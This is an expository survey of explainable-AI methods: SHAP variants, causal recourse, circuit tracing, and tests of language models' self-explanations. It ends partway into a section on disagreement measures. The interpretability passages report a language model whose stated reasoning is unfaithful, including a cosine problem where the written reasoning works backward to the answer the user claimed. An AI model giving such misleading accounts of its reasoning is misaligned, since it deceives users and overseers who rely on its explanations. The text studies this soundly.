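Suppose a model returns x², and people want to raise their output by at least 1 but can move x by at most 2. Anyone with x below −0.75 has to move left, anyone above 0.75 has to move right, and for anyone in between, both directions work. Now suppose an explanation gives each person an arrow showing which way to move. If the arrow changes continuously with x, it must shrink to zero somewhere in the middle range, because it points left at one end and right at the other. A person at that point gets no advice, even though moving in either direction would work.

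Fokkema and colleagues prove that the problem arises for almost any reasonable goal. They assume that people care only about the model's outputs before and after the change, that some people aren't satisfied yet but could be, and that the possible inputs include a straight line longer than the distance a person can move. Then there is always some continuous model for which no method can both give recourse and be robust. We should expect the problem in many models that people use, since x² has it, though the theorem doesn't prove that every model does.

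They illustrate it with a program that accepts profile pictures only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If both are equally bright, making the background either lighter or darker would help. For such a picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all returned flat maps. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive value, even though brightening the whole picture wouldn't change the contrast.

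No method can guarantee both robustness and recourse. SmoothGrad is always robust, so it sometimes fails to give recourse. For example, its score for x² is 2x, which is zero at x = 0. Counterfactuals always give recourse when it is available, so they sometimes change abruptly between similar inputs. Two almost identical applicants can then get opposite advice, and both can be advised correctly. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority if the explanation is meant to provide it.

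The exact points where the advice jumps are usually rare, but the problem can affect many more people than those at these points, because anyone close to one has a near neighbour who gets very different advice.

The conflict does not arise for some models. If people want a particular class and can change any feature, the closest counterfactual gives both properties whenever the accepted inputs form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few neural networks will. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning all the directions that work instead of choosing one. In the x² example, people in the middle range would then learn that they can move either way.

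## Causes in the model and causes in the world

Telling someone to change one feature assumes that the others will stay the same. This is true in the lender's files, where anyone can edit one entry without touching the rest, but in the world changing one thing often changes others.

Suppose somebody guarantees a loan exactly when the applicant has a steady income. We can write this as x3 := x1, where := means "gets its value from". Changing x1 then changes x3, but changing x3 doesn't change x1. Debts are unrelated to both. If the applicant (1,1,1) loses her job, her guarantor withdraws and the classifier refuses her, but it still approves her if we change only x1 in her file.

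So "her income made no difference to the approval" and "she got the loan because of her income" can both be true. The first is about the classifier alone, while the second is about a larger system that includes the people who decide whether to act as guarantors. A steady income is a but-for cause of the approval in that larger system, although no single feature is a but-for cause in the classifier.

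Researchers call a set of equations like x3 := x1 a structural causal model, and the arrows between its quantities a causal graph. They write do(x1 = 0) for an intervention that sets x1 to 0 and lets the consequences follow. Setting a quantity to a value differs from observing that it has that value. If we observe that an applicant has no guarantor, we can infer that she has no steady income. But if her guarantor withdraws because of a family quarrel, she still has her job.

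### How to fill in the features we don't know

SHAP scores depend on the output we expect when we know only some of the features. If the features are correlated, there are two common ways to calculate it:

- The conditional method averages over people who share the known values.
- The interventional method, also called marginal, puts the known values into the input and draws the unknown ones from the whole population, even if the two don't go together.

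*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a model that uses one of two identical features. Suppose a second lender's classifier approves everyone with a steady income and nobody else. The lender's files also record whether each applicant has a company pension, but the classifier ignores this. Half of all applicants have both and half have neither. The table explains the approval of an applicant who has both.

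| What we know | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Pension only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of income** | **1/4** | **1/2** |
| **Score of pension** | **1/4** | **0** |

The conditional and interventional expectations differ only in the row for the pension. Everyone with a pension has a steady income, so learning about the pension raises the conditional expectation to 1. Writing "pension" into a random applicant's file changes nothing, so the interventional expectation stays at 1/2. With the conditional method, the pension therefore adds 1/2 if we learn it first and 0 if we learn it second, which averages to 1/4.

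The pension gets a nonzero score even if the correlation is imperfect. If the two features agree for 90% of applicants, and half of applicants still have each feature, the conditional scores are 0.3 for income and 0.2 for the pension. The pension's score falls to zero only if the features are independent.

Janzing and his co-authors conclude that the interventional method is the right one. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. The numbers cause the output, and we can change one without affecting the others, however strongly the real features depend on each other. On this view, a score should describe the technical system, and causal relations outside the computer are irrelevant. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used the interventional calculation as an approximation because it was easier. Janzing and his co-authors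 think the interventional calculation should have been the definition, and they warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

The usual objection to the interventional method is that it evaluates the model on inputs that can't occur. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give the example of census records that combine "never married" with "husband". In the first lender's world, (0,1,1) is such an input. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) objects that a model's behaviour on these inputs can be arbitrary, so it isn't good evidence of how the model normally behaves. This is a serious concern for a flexible model trained on real data, because its training never required correct outputs for those inputs. But it doesn't make the interventional score a false description of the function.

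### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither method is right in general. The interventional method is true to the model, while the conditional method is true to the correlations in the data. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, because it correlates with features the model does use. They suggest that conditional scores could help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers left out, though they add that one could also just look at the correlations.

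They then tried to show that each method is better for some purpose. In the first experiment, a model predicted whether borrowers on LendingClub would default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by score and set up to ten of them, one at a time, to the population average. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

The design made this result almost certain. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is how much the output changes when we set the feature to its average. The test only edits files, though the researchers describe it as helping hypothetical applicants. A real applicant who reduces one debt may also change her savings, so the experiment can't show whether she should follow the ranking.

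The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. The researchers picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on these. They then trained a model that tends to pick just a few genes from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores did. This makes sense because the model may have left out a gene that affects the response and used a correlated one instead, and the conditional method gives the omitted gene some of the credit. But it also gives credit to correlated genes that don't affect the response, so scores that are true to the data can still be wrong about the causes.

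As of 2026, researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or interventional Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, default to the interventional one. A "SHAP score" reported without its version is incomplete, because the choice of version can determine whether a feature the model doesn't use scores zero.

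### Adding causal knowledge to the scores

Neither method uses the direction of causation. In the first lender's world, x1 and x3 always have the same value, so the conditional method has to treat them as equally informative, even though income determines the guarantor and not the other way round.

Frye and colleagues add the direction by changing which orders count. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, instead of over all orders, and they use conditional expectations. The user doesn't need a full causal graph. Even one known fact, such as that age comes before education, rules out some orders. (One can also do the reverse and put effects first, which favours immediate causes over root causes.)

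Putting causes first can change a ranking a lot. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and averaged the scores over many people. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary score but the largest asymmetric one. It is informative about marital status, occupation and working hours, and the asymmetric score credits that information to sex instead of to those features. The small ordinary score might have wrongly reassured someone checking the network for discrimination.

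Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the expected output instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here we set the features in S to the person's values, let these changes affect the other features, and average over whatever is still unknown. This is an intervention in the world, so the result can differ from that of the "interventional" method, which intervenes only on the model's inputs. Using the word "intervention" for both has caused a lot of confusion.

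The four versions give different scores to the same person. The table shows their scores for the refusal of (0,1,0), the applicant who lost her job and then her guarantor. We assume that x3 := x1, that half of all applicants have a steady income, and that half have no unpaid debts.

| Method | x1 (income) | x2 (no debts) | x3 (guarantor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −5/24 | 1/24 | −1/3 |
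| Conditional | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Asymmetric | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal | −11/24 | 1/24 | −1/12 |

Each row adds up to −1/2, the fall from an average output of 1/2 to 0. The interventional method ranks the missing guarantor first, and the causal method ranks the missing income first by a wide margin. Both rankings are correct. The classifier depends more on the guarantor, and in this world people lack a guarantor because they lack an income.

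Heskes and colleagues also split each causal score into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the expected output when we set the feature's value in the input and keep the distribution of the other unknown features fixed. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. In three of the six orders, we set the applicant's income before her guarantor. Income then contributes −1/2, all of it indirect, because the guarantor withdraws. In the other three orders, the guarantor has already gone, and income contributes −1/4 once and −1/2 twice, all of it direct. Averaging over the six orders gives −1/4 indirect and −5/24 direct, which add up to −11/24. The interventional method measures only direct effects, and it gives income −5/24.

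Heskes and colleagues' example with real data is a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. The interventional scores for season and temperature were almost the same on both days, but 13 degrees is cool for early October and warm for December. Asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to the season, while causal scores divided it between season and temperature and explained the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues find the causal version the most natural, but they did not ask any users and say user studies should check this.

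Choosing the version that divides the credit best is partly a matter of taste. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that causal Shapley values still give some credit to an effect of the root cause, because some orders set the effect while the cause is unknown. This is why the guarantor gets −1/12 in the table. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) makes the opposite criticism of asymmetric values, that a cause's score doesn't depend on the actual value of its effect.

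Asymmetric values also have a more technical weakness. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1, and we explain an input that gets the output 1. By symmetry, both features score 1/4. If we declare that the first feature comes before the second, even though it doesn't influence the second, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 1/2. The causal scores stay at 1/4, as one would hope, since nothing about the world has changed.

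### The best action need not be the nearest counterfactual

Recourse is a good practical test of this because people who follow the advice have to act in the world. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The lender approves her if her salary plus five times her savings reaches $225,000, and her total is $200,000. If she changes only one feature, she needs either $5,000 more in savings, which is the nearest counterfactual, or $25,000 more in salary.

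But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary. If she earns $10,000 more, her savings rise by $3,000 without any further effort, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly $225,000. The resulting input is further from the original than the nearest counterfactual is, since both features have changed. But she acted only on her salary, which by the researchers' measure took about half as much effort as reaching the nearest counterfactual.

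The first lender's classifier gives an even simpler example. An applicant with nothing in her favour, (0,0,0), has one nearest counterfactual, (0,0,1), which amounts to advising her to find a guarantor. If people guarantee loans only for those with a steady income, she may well fail. Testing one change at a time in her file would also suggest that a steady job (x1) is no help, since the classifier refuses (1,0,0). But if she actually finds a steady job, she gets a guarantor as a result, and the classifier approves (1,0,1).

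Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the features named in a counterfactual produces exactly that counterfactual only if those features don't affect any others. They propose searching for the easiest action instead of the nearest input. To predict what an action would do to a particular person, they use her current features to infer everything about her that the causal equations don't determine, change the features she acts on, and recompute the rest.

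They also prove that the least-effort action never takes more effort than an action read off a counterfactual. This is true almost by definition, because the search for the least-effort action considers both. For 50 people whom a model had classed as credit risks, following the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than the least-effort action with one kind of model and 65% more with another. In one case, a 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years to follow the counterfactual, while the least-effort action was to wait one year and borrow $800 less.

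These savings exist only if the causal model is right. The researchers drew the graph themselves, fitted its equations to the data, and measured the savings inside the resulting model. They did not test them on real applicants who waited a year and applied again.

How the applicant changes her savings also matters. She could put a gift from her family into her savings account and keep saving 30% of her salary, or she could fix her savings at some amount whatever she earns. Both change her savings, but only the first keeps them tied to her salary, so the two can have different effects if her salary later rises.

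### When the assumed graph is wrong

All these methods need causal knowledge that users rarely have. *shapr* (2025) describes a program of the same name for calculating such scores. Its users specify an order of causes and effects among groups of features. For causal Shapley values, they also specify whether the features within each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect each other. Recourse needs even more causal knowledge, and *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) says that the full structural model required for an individual's outcome is almost never available.

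Heskes and colleagues compare a world in which season affects temperature with one in which temperature affects season, keeping the model and the joint distribution of the two features the same. If the model uses only temperature, season gets a nonzero causal score in the first world and zero in the second, while the conditional scores are the same in both. No amount of data on these two features alone can show which causal graph, and therefore which causal score, is correct.

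*Causal SHAP* (2025) uses causal discovery algorithms to infer its causal graph from data. It weights each feature by its estimated effect on the target, so a feature with no path to the target scores zero. If the algorithm misses an arrow, a real cause can disappear from the explanation. The weighting could also hide a feature that the model relies on but that has no effect on the real outcome, and someone debugging the model needs to see such features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes that the graph is known and acknowledges that its scores are sensitive to errors in it. *Rule of Thumb* calls it impractical to require a causal model when people are building and explaining many models in quick succession.

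Some sensitivity to the graph is desirable, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) argues. If a change to the graph alters which features can come first, a method meant to use causal order should give different scores. A user can therefore try several plausible graphs to see whether the ranking stays the same.

In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) study how to recommend recourse when several causal graphs fit the data. In their example, the data on a mortgage applicant can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under either and takes only slightly more effort. One of their two methods recommends an action only if it works under every graph that fits the data, and the other accepts an action that works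 under a chosen share of those graphs.

The methods were tested on simulated people, whose true causal model is known. The hardest setting had 20 features and 20 possible graphs, and the more lenient method required success under 80% of the graphs.

| | Must work under all graphs | Must work under 80% of graphs |
|---|---|---|
| People offered an action, out of 1,000 | 341 | 436 |
| Actions that really worked | 251 | 184 |
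| Share that really worked | 74% | 42% |

The lenient method gave advice to more people but helped fewer of them. It could ignore four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four. Yet all 436 of its actions passed a fresh check against the estimated causal models, so passing such a check is weak evidence that an action will work in the world.

The strict method has the opposite problem. In a loan study with eight candidate graphs, it found an action for 92% of applicants when they could change their savings directly, but for only 2% when they couldn't. Even when it finds an action, the result depends on the true graph being among the candidates and on there being no hidden common causes. Li and colleagues could ensure both conditions in a simulation, but a lender could not.

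An action can also change the prediction without changing the outcome it predicts. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. The score goes up, but the person is no more likely to repay. If many people do this, the lender retrains its model and advice to open such accounts stops working. They therefore let each action affect both the features and the true outcome, and look for models that remain accurate after people respond to them. They identify the problem convincingly, but their solution is less convincing for an ordinary lender because it assumes a linear model and a known causal graph.

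*CAS* (2026) makes the same distinction for scores. LIME and SHAP explain a prediction, but someone deciding what to do usually wants to know the difference between two outcomes, one with the action and one without. An action can affect the outcome even if the features it changes get little credit for the prediction.

### A test for real conflict

A causal account and a score conflict only if they concern the same system, the same intervention and the same contrast.

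The system can be the classifier, the inside of a neural network, the classifier together with the world that supplies its inputs, or the real outcome, such as repayment. The two opening claims about the applicant's income are compatible because they concern different systems. Interventions can also differ within one system, as with the two ways of raising one's savings.

The contrast is the alternative that we compare the actual case with. People usually leave it out, so it is easy to overlook. "The temperature lowered the predicted number of bike rentals on 3 December" may be true compared with the whole year, while "the temperature raised it" may be true compared with a normal December day.

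A score averages over many interventions, so we usually have to work out what it implies before comparing it with a causal claim. A nonzero exact interventional score implies that the classifier's output depends on the feature for at least some inputs, which contradicts the claim that the classifier ignores the feature. A nonzero conditional score doesn't contradict that claim, as the pension example shows.

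Two causal accounts can also conflict. Suppose one analyst believes that x3 := x1. Another believes that x1 := x3, because the guarantors are the applicants' employers and dismiss anyone they no longer want to support. They disagree about what would happen to the applicant (1,1,1) if her guarantor withdrew. The first expects the input (1,1,0) and an approval, and the second expects (0,1,0) and a refusal. Both are considering the same system, intervention and contrast, so at least one of them is wrong. Querying the classifier can't settle the disagreement, because they agree about the classifier. The lender's old files can't settle it either, because income and guarantor always go together under both accounts. The analysts would have to find out what happened to someone whose guarantor withdrew for an unrelated reason.

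## Inputs, internal mechanisms and a language model's own account

Querying the lender's classifier can't show how guarantors behave or how the classifier works inside. Suppose one program computes c = (x1 and x2) and approves the applicant if c or x3 is 1. Another computes a = (x1 or x3) and b = (x2 or x3), and approves the applicant if a and b are both 1. The programs give the same output for all eight possible inputs, so they have the same rules, counterfactuals and exact SHAP scores.

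We can still tell them apart by changing a value in the middle of the calculation. For the applicant (1,1,1), setting c to 0 in the first program doesn't change the approval, because x3 is still 1, but setting a to 0 in the second program leads to a refusal.

Neural networks raise the same issue on a much larger scale. They pass the input through layers of simple units, or neurons, and nobody writes down what the intermediate values mean. Researchers look for the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, which they call a circuit. They search mostly by intervening on internal values and observing what changes, so a circuit is a causal explanation of the model's internal workings.

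We can ask a language model, a neural network that produces text, for its reasons, which gives us a third kind of explanation. The answer may be a claim about which inputs mattered or about the steps of the computation, and these claims need different tests.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that their employer, Anthropic, released in 2024. Because a single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a replacement model in which 30 million units that are easier to interpret stand in for the neurons. The paper calls these units "features", but they are not input features. For one prompt at a time, the researchers traced which units influenced which others, removed the weak connections and grouped similar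 units by hand.

The resulting graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on that model. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" units and activated "California" units instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so two mechanisms contributed to the same answer.

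For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths:

- One path estimated the size of the sum. Units for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activated units for "the sum is near 92".
- The other path worked out the last digit. Units for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activated units for "the sum ends in 5".

The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. When the researchers asked how it had got this, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens to get 9. They also traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found that the same units were involved.

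The two accounts agree that the model added 6 and 9 to get the last digit. They differ about the tens: the model's explanation includes a carried 1, while the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process. This seems plausible, since texts about addition describe the school method.

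Explanations based on the inputs can't help us choose between the accounts. If the model adds two-digit numbers correctly, changing any one of the four digits changes the answer, whichever method it uses. Each digit is therefore a contrastive explanation by itself, and the only abductive explanation contains all four. From outside, only wrong answers could reveal a difference, because forgetting to carry produces different mistakes from estimating badly.

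Whether the accounts contradict each other depends on how complete the graph is. If the model's answer means that a carried 1 helped to produce 95, and the graph shows every step, they can't both be true. But the tracing method leaves out a lot:

- The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly. The researchers fill the gaps with error terms, which nobody can interpret.
- The method doesn't explain attention, the part of the model that moves information between positions in the text. It copies the attention pattern from the original model and treats it as fixed. In a French prompt about the opposite of "small", one crucial interaction seemed to run through attention and was invisible to the method.
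- Removing weak connections and grouping units by hand simplify the graph further.

The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes. They also warn that, for some effects, their way of intervening guarantees agreement with the graph, so they rely mostly on changes in the model's final output.

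One such change comes from a different text, a list of scientific references in which the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The same "6 plus 9" unit was active because the year before the journal's founding ended in 9. Replacing this unit with one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the unit helps determine the last digit. But it doesn't show which of the two accounts of 36 + 59 is correct, because both include the step from 6 and 9 to 5.

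Interventions on the estimate are more relevant. In the same line of work, suppressing the units that represent the rough sizes of 36 and 59 weakened the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path. The estimate therefore seems to be part of the computation, yet the model's explanation doesn't mention it. The explanation describes a correct way to derive 95, but it is at best an incomplete account of how the model did so. A carrying step could still exist in the untraced part of the computation, though there is no evidence of one.

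Sometimes a false account has consequences that we can test from outside the model. In another case from the paper, the user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model's written reasoning gave 0.8 as the cosine, and the graph suggested that the model had obtained this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one, although a cosine doesn't depend on what the user claims. In an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested. An ordinary counterfactual would have exposed the false account of the cosine, but no change to the two numbers could have exposed the false account of the addition.

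### Many circuits can pass the same tests

Even if a traced circuit passes every test, another circuit might too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

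They searched in both directions that researchers use for larger models. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

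The second is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that correspond to the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the two outputs still agreed. After they set aside redundant variants, 159 matches passed perfectly, including matches for both algorithms.

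One neuron can have several correct readings. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that its activity is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activity above 0 as "on", the neuron computes "or". If we count only 2 as "on", it computes "and". Both readings fit its activity on all four combinations of inputs.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on single logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These figures leave out networks in which they found no explanation, and the first pair is an undercount because they skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm.

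Méloux and colleagues call most of these explanations incompatible, meaning that they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or different places in the network. Explanations that are incompatible in this sense don't necessarily contradict each other. There can be 85 circuits that are each able to compute XOR alone, just as {3} and {1,2} can each guarantee the same approval. A contradiction arises only if someone claims that one of the circuits is the only mechanism the network uses. Méloux and colleagues think that researchers often assume such uniqueness, and their results show that passing the usual tests doesn't justify the assumption.

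One of the two replies Méloux and colleagues discuss is to make the tests stricter. Preferring the simplest circuit isn't enough, because several explanations remained equally simple in their experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. A more promising idea is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. Suppose a network contains two separate copies of the lender's formula and approves an applicant if either copy does. Each copy would pass a test that runs it alone. Under the stricter test, only a description that mentions both copies would count as a complete explanation. Méloux and colleagues also mention a proposal to judge explanations by many criteria at once.

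The other reply is to accept several valid descriptions, as long as each lets us predict or control the model. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

I find the second reply convincing for prediction but not for control, because removing a behaviour requires knowing what else could produce it. In the network with two copies, knowing either copy is enough to predict every decision. But if an engineer knows about only one copy and deletes it to stop the network from approving loans, the network's decisions won't change.

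It isn't clear how much of this applies to large language models. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. Real models perform far more tasks than that. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each can be combined with the whole earlier part of the network, so the full network has at least as many. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

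### Testing a model's explanations of its own answers

We can test a language model's explanations without looking inside the model if they make claims about how its answers depend on the input. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested three kinds of self-explanation this way in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*

| Kind | What the researchers asked the model for | When the explanation passes |
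|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A small edit to the text that would give the opposite answer | The model gives that answer for the edited text |
| Important words | A list of words without which it couldn't answer | The model answers "unknown" once those words are blanked out |
| Redaction | A copy of the text with the important words blanked out | The model answers "unknown" for the copy |

In one example, the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 judged a candidate unsuitable for a senior programming job. The researchers asked it for an edit to the CV, of at most five words, that would reverse this judgement. The model replaced a biology degree with one in computer science, and it answered "yes" for the edited CV. They asked for the second judgement in a new conversation because the model might otherwise have answered "yes" only because it had been asked for the edit.

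The results varied by model and task. For judging whether a film review was positive, counterfactuals did best for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 (70B) gave reliable counterfactuals only for film reviews, and reliable lists of important words only for answering simple questions about a short story and judging whether one text follows from another. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general. At the least, a model that passes one of these tests may still fail another, even on the same task.

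A failed test has a definite meaning here because the researchers asked specifically for the words that the model couldn't do without, not for words that are sufficient. If a review calls a film both "excellent" and "wonderful", a list that contains only "excellent" therefore fails.

A pass is weaker evidence than it seems, mainly because a model can pass without any special knowledge of itself. Most people could turn a positive review into one that nearly any language model would call negative. Madsen and colleagues note that a model might pass because it imitates people well both when judging reviews and when editing them. A model could also pass the redaction test by blanking out the whole text, though Madsen and colleagues didn't see this happen.

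Researchers have continued to use these tests. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies them to the same three kinds of explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) focused on counterfactuals. They tested ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from about 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, on two tasks, judging film reviews and judging how two sentences are logically related.

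Larger models were much better at changing their own answers. The correlation between a model's size and its success rate was 0.87, and each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. This can't continue for long, because the six or so doublings between the smallest and largest models already add up to more than 70 points. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the right answer, with a correlation of 0.78.

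Kalyvas and colleagues infer that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions, but the results fit equally well with larger models simply being better editors. One way to test this would be to give each model's edits to the other models. If the edits changed the other models' answers just as often, they would be evidence about film reviews rather than about the model that wrote them.

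The results also depended on how the researchers asked. When they told the model to identify the reasons for its answer first and then edit those parts of the text, its edits were smaller and matched the human evidence better, but they changed its answer less often. Explanations can therefore look more sensible to people while describing the model less accurately, and comparing them only with human judgement would have favoured this less accurate version.

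Both model families date from 2024. The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable and may well do better on these tests, but the study doesn't cover them. The tests also don't apply to claims about internal steps. For example, the model's account of how it added 36 and 59 doesn't mention any change to the input that should change the answer, so checking it requires looking inside the model.

### Rules about internal concepts

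Rules usually describe inputs, while circuits describe internal steps. But we can also apply the definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations to internal values. As an example, we can return to the lender's two programs and the applicant (1,1,1), assuming that the only possible change is to set an internal value to 0.

| | First program: c or x3 | Second program: a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | {c} and {x3} | {a, b} |
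| Contrastive explanations | {c, x3} | {a} and {b} |

The programs have the same rules about inputs but different rules about internal values. In the first program, either of two conditions is enough for the approval, while in the second, the approval requires both a and b.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, do this for neural networks that classify images. They split a network into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into a class. To measure how strongly the numbers represent concepts such as "harbour" or "forest", they use CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. A phrase such as "a photo of a harbour" therefore gives a direction for the concept. A mathematical translation connects CLIP's space with that of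 the network.

To erase a concept, they change the numbers so that the numbers no longer point towards or away from the concept's direction. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that, if left intact, keeps the prediction the same whatever else we erase. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. One of their search programs uses the duality between the two kinds of explanation to find both together.

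The method was tested on three kinds of classifier and two sets of images, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. A single image often had dozens or hundreds of explanations, but a few short ones covered many images. In each of the four main cases, such as all the images that one network correctly classified as cars, there was at least one way of erasing concepts for which five or fewer explanations covered every image.

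Some of the explanations were strange. One of the most common for images of ships combined "boat", "sea" and "wreck" with "sausage". The classifier may rely on something irrelevant, or the direction labelled "sausage" may represent something else, such as a long rounded shape. The concept names come from CLIP, so an error in translating between the classifier's space and CLIP's would produce odd names even if the classifier relied on relevant features.

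The explanations also depend on how one erases a concept. Canizales and colleagues compared three methods, and none was consistently the best. One method often changed the predictions of one type of network even when there was nothing to erase, so they didn't use it for that type. As with the choice of a comparison for SHAP scores, two explanations that use different erasure methods can differ and both be correct.

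So the method expresses rules and internal causes in the same terms, but only for the last part of the network. It can show that "harbour" was enough for the head to return "ship", but not how the encoder got from pixels to "harbour", which a circuit would describe.

The claim that a set of concepts is "enough" also needs caution, because it depends on an assumption. With 300 concepts, nobody can check every combination of erasures, so the researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original one. If this is true, they only need to erase everything outside the set once and see whether the prediction stays the same.

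They tested the assumption by taking sets that had passed this check and restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. In the eight cases with enough images, the prediction stayed the same between 53% and 99% of the time, and in five of them less than 76% of the time. They call this the great majority, which is fair for some of the classifiers but not for the one at 53%. The abductive explanations therefore don't provide the guarantee in the original definition.

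The contrastive explanations don't have this problem. If erasing only part of a set changed the prediction, that part would be a smaller explanation, so it is enough to check the smaller sets as well. Canizales and colleagues prove that their simplified definition gives exactly the right contrastive explanations even when the assumption fails.

Contrastive explanations can therefore help catch false rules. As with input features, an abductive and a contrastive explanation of the same prediction must overlap. The paper gives "harbour" as an abductive explanation for images of ships, and "bay" together with "countryside" as a contrastive one. These share no concept, so they can't both be correct for the same image. The researchers point out that different explanations apply to different images, so this pair needn't be an error. But if the lists for a single image contain such a pair, the abductive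 explanation is false. We can detect this by comparing the lists, without running the network again.

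## Measuring agreement, and producing it

An abductive and a contrastive explanation of the same prediction must share a feature, so if they don't, something is wrong. Most other pairs of explanations have no such test, so researchers measure how similar they are instead. Low similarity could come from an error, from different settings, or from two good answers to different questions.

### Six measures

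Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, proposed six measures that later work often starts from (the final version of their paper appeared in 2024). Each measure compares two lists of feature scores for the same prediction. Four of them use only the top k features of each list, ranked by absolute score:

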